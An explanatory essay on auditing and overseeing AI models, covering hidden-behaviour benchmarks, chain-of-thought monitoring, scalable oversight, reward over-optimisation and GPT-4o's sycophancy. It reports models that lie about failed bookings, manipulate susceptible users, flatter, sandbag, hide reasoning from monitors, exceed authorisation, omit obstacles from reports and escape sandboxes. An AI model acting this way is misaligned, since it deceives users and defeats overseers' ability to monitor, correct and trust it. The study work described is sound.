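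Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using an AI agent instead, which can investigate the same model many times. The agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, and one weakness was that it tended to fix on an early guess. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

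At 13% each, five independent attempts would include at least one success about half the time:

1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50

Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the five. With an ordinary model, nobody could look up the answer.

The agents succeeded largely by using interpretability tools, which examine activity inside the network, and by searching the training data. An outsider who can only chat with a model can do neither. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game that it used to test them, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

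Even with access to a model's internals, it is hard to find out what the model is hiding. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In one test of extracting a secret, the trained model succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

An audit can also look for *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a game with ten models and one team of investigators, and cautions that this is too small a sample to estimate detection rates. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the investigators could not identify the sandbagging models from their inputs and outputs alone.

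### How often automated audits succeed

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of training the model to show it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

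An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of them 16 times with each set of tools. It could make 10 guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that had the target continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
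| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Extra information sometimes made the agent worse. With the honesty tool applied, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. The agent also underused some good tools. When it had to write its own text for the target to continue, it never tried this in two-thirds of its investigations.

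Rare behaviours were especially easy to miss. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic has little chance of seeing this. The auditing agent did much better with a tool that had the model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies. The imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

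The training method made as much difference as the tools did. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, then learned to conceal it by imitating answers that revealed nothing. The agent succeeded with 51.3% of these, averaged over all the tools. Other models learned from examples of the behaviour, and their later training also penalised confessions. The agent succeeded with an average of only 22.2% of those, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The operator of an ordinary model doesn't know which group it resembles more.

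The models in a benchmark may also lack the behaviours they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models by two criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed much. The paper's auditing method worked on all seven, but this doesn't show whether it would detect weaker or rarer behaviours.

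Even a perfect score on such a benchmark would leave some doubt about ordinary models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary considerably with how researchers implanted a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether tools that find implanted behaviours also find ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect natural ones may be harder to find, because narrow training changes a small part of the network, whereas a fault that develops throughout training may be more spread out.

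People can still add a lot to an automated audit. Treutlein and colleagues mixed their three saboteurs with two harmless models and gave a colleague two hours to tell them apart. An automated auditor had already produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. The colleague classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing.

By itself, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged most of the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but its averages and overall summaries obscured them, much as a feed's dashboard can obscure a harm to one user in a hundred. The colleague found those two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This test was easier than a real one might be, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or to recognise an audit.

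### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can reveal things that the answer does not. If a model's code passes every test, the chain of thought may show whether the model solved the problem or looked for a way to pass the tests without solving it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said that monitoring this text helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

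A model's written reasoning is part of its behaviour, so it may not reflect everything that led to the answer. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing such reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

This evidence became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra could deliberately underperform or carry out sabotage tasks without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

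Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. They show that Astra can sometimes do this, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, so it suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two findings are hard to interpret together if the flags depended partly on written reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaves 10 times and the monitor flags 8 of those cases, while Astra gets 4 flags. Astra may have misbehaved 5 times, with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 10 times, with the monitor catching only 40%.

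An operator can tell these cases apart by planting known incidents and counting how many the monitor catches, or by checking what the model did without relying on what it wrote. OpenAI similarly concludes that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning.

### When the overseer is weaker than the system

All these methods depend on someone who can judge the evidence. This becomes harder when a model writes code or arguments that its overseers can't fully follow. Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for ways that a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including having models debate each other and criticise their own work.

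Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success falls as the gap in ability widens. They had language models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They then rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

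With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a rating 400 points below the opponent's it is about 9%.

Engels and colleagues also analysed *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Anthropic already does something similar by using existing Claude models to help assess new ones. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. The table applies their formula to a model 400 points stronger than the first overseer in two games. In the even game, equally able players each win half the time. In the other, the rules favour the overseer, which beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time.

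| Number of checks | Even game | Game that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

In the even game, adding checks only creates more chances to fail. In the other game, a second check helps but a third is too many. An operator therefore needs a task in which overseeing is easier than deceiving. Adding more overseers can't make up for the lack of such a task.

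Engels and colleagues estimated how often nested oversight would succeed in their four games when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a disguised player through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
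| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate did best partly because more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But a judge could get a single debate right half the time by guessing, and the setup assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

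These percentages are useful mainly for comparing tasks, not for forecasting real accidents. The hidden faults in the code were often obvious to people, and in Wargames a third model decided whether the fictional AI had escaped. The researchers measured general ability by how people rated the models' chat answers, which they acknowledge is imperfect. Still, the results suggest that an overseer who settles arguments well may be poor at finding faults in code.

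*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a study which found that weak language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the gap in ability became too large. The paper argues that researchers also need to decide when to oversee a system, because checking everything takes a lot of resources.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a way to supervise AI agents during use, with formal guarantees. It draws on *conformal* methods, which use past cases to set a threshold for caution that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Such guarantees generally require new cases to resemble the old ones. In CoinRun, a threshold set on the training levels would have given no warning, because the program reached the coin until the researchers moved it.

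## Do developers steer language models any better?

A language model's developer can ask people which answers they prefer before releasing the model. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* turns those preferences into a training target. Like a feed's predicted replies, this target is a proxy and can fail in similar ways.

### Training on human approval

People compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one. They can judge only a tiny fraction of what a model might write, so the developer trains another network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the standard formula, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

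1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%.

The language model then answers a large number of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of this has a counterpart in a feed:

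| | Feed | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Likes, replies, viewing time | Comparisons between answers, thumbs up or down |
| What a model learns to predict | Whether a user will reply | Which answer people will prefer |
| What the operator sets by hand | Weights on predicted actions | Weights on different reward signals |
| What the score does | Orders posts that other people wrote | Changes the model that writes the answers |

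Unlike X's scoring weights, the weights on reward signals act only during training, so a developer who changes them has to train the language model again. A language model can also exploit a faulty score more than a feed can, because it can learn to write whatever the reward model overrates, while a feed can only choose among existing posts, at least until authors adapt.

### How hard can a developer push?

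OpenAI researchers measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

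The simplest method they tried works much like a feed. The language model writes n answers to a request, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The researchers expressed the strength of this selection as a distance, d, from the original model's behaviour:

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Quality, as the gold model judged it, followed this curve:

Quality = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β.

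| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

The small model's score keeps rising down the whole table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the curve was d(α − β log d). This curve also rises and then falls, though the researchers doubted that it holds for very small distances.

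"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its formula for best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks the answer it scores highest, on tests with up to 1,000 answers, then uses it to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons to train them on gave better results. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model as a safeguard, but it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

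Developers have since found ways to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, but these methods still lead to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

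Aouad and colleagues worked out how much extra comparisons help. In their theory, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance the developer allows, measured as d². Once K exceeds what the data can support, raising it further adds nothing and may do harm. In tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted effect of M fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons.

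This is better forecasting than Facebook managed in 2018, but it depends on having a gold model to check against. Aouad and colleagues also used a large model in place of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work. A developer whose standard is what people would think on reflection has no gold score to plot and must use other evidence to decide when to stop.

### The update that flattered people

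In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May adds that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

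As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal at 1, no thumbs | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Main signal at 1, thumbs at 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Main signal at 0.7, no thumbs | 0.70 | 0.42 |
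| Main signal at 0.7, thumbs at 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With either change alone, the honest answer still ranks above the flattering one, but the two changes together reverse that order. A team that tested each change separately would have approved both.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

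The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the *system prompt*, the written instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the new instructions quickly reduced much of the harm. A system prompt is the closest thing a language model has to a scoring weight, since the operator can change it without retraining. But nobody can calculate in advance how a sentence in the prompt will affect the model's responses, as they can calculate how a weight will affect the scores of two posts.

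OpenAI had a clearer aim here than Facebook had in 2018, because its published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. It did not predict that the update would conflict with those guidelines, but it corrected the fault within days. The explanation comes from OpenAI itself, and neither account reports a test of whether removing the thumbs signal stopped the flattery.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That weighting may reduce flattery that people tire of, but a user can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with her.

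### Learning whom to manipulate

User ratings have another weakness that ratings from paid strangers mostly lack, because a chatbot can learn about the person rating it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might do with that information. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to be safe. They had other language models play the users and rate its answers, and repeatedly retrained it on the best and worst conversations.

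In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip so that the user would drop the idea. In another setting, users described temptations such as drugs or violence, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

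Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded this. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background, encouraged their harmful habits, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The details suggested that these users were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint.

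Harm like this is hard to find. If a model mistreated only the 2% of users who were susceptible, and mistreated all of them, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would still have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted these users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the model's test scores but hardly reduced the harm. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

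Like the simulations of recommenders that polarise users, the experiment can't show how many susceptible people exist or how real users would react. GPT-4o offers some support from real use, since OpenAI thinks users' ratings favoured agreeable answers, but nothing in its accounts suggests the model singled anyone out. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model over up to 10 steps, which in theory should encourage longer schemes, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

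### Training a model to win an audience

Companies and campaigns can also tune language models to write the posts that social media feeds rank. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. A language model playing 20 people chose between them, and the researchers trained the writing model on the winning message and on the simulated audience's thoughts about both.

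The table compares the trained models with the originals. The problem is misrepresenting the product in sales, and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Messages with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
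| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80.

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's result on the social media task. That rise amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both models, two training methods and five measures.

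The audience was artificial, but El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. Authors who use models like these could adapt to a feed much faster than the Polish parties did after 2018. They could also end up misleading people without deciding to, if they kept training the model on whatever the audience preferred.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

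Newer models also act as *agents*, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers therefore have to control the models' actions as well as their text. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at taking only the actions that a user or developer had authorised.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unauthorised *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the figure for Sol as 6.3%. In some tests, Astra went ahead with the attack even after the institute had told it that anything unlisted was out of bounds.

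The two findings may be compatible. The institute's tests covered only cybersecurity and ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. A more skilled model will also complete more of the attacks it attempts. On 9 September OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's safety tests, to caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

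Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

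The same model was less "lazy", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. If an agent that has learned to persist lacks the password for a folder it needs, it may look for another way in when the user would rather it asked. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline, so it had evidently recognised the fault before it could explain it.

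On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. Because the summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

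Withholding the model was still a real correction, and it required a commercial sacrifice. The replacement arrived nearly two months later, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI as in a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers. Facebook had faced a similar choice in its "bad for the world" test and launched the version that did not reduce sessions.

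### How the problem differs from steering a feed

Developers release language models in distinct versions, so they have a clear point at which to decide against a release. They can also keep an old version and bring it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A social media feed, by contrast, keeps changing as people post and the system learns from their reactions. Its operator can decline to launch a new scoring formula, but restoring an old one won't bring back the authors who have left or undo the habits of those who stayed.

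A developer can also learn more before launch, because it can test a model in thousands of invented situations without involving users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether the model would respect warnings and whether it would deceive users about a broken search tool. A feed's operator can't rehearse how political parties will respond to a new ranking formula. But a language model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, so its similar scores are harder to interpret. A ranking model gets the same kind of input in an A/B test as in ordinary use, so it has no obvious way to tell them apart.

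Tests also cover less of what a language model can do. A ranking system puts posts in order, however complicated the effects may be, while the same language model may be used to write software and to discuss a divorce. Developers can't write tests for uses they haven't noticed. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a priority.

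An agent can also cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access, got through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and other work with its most capable models, and resumed training only after cutting off their internet access.
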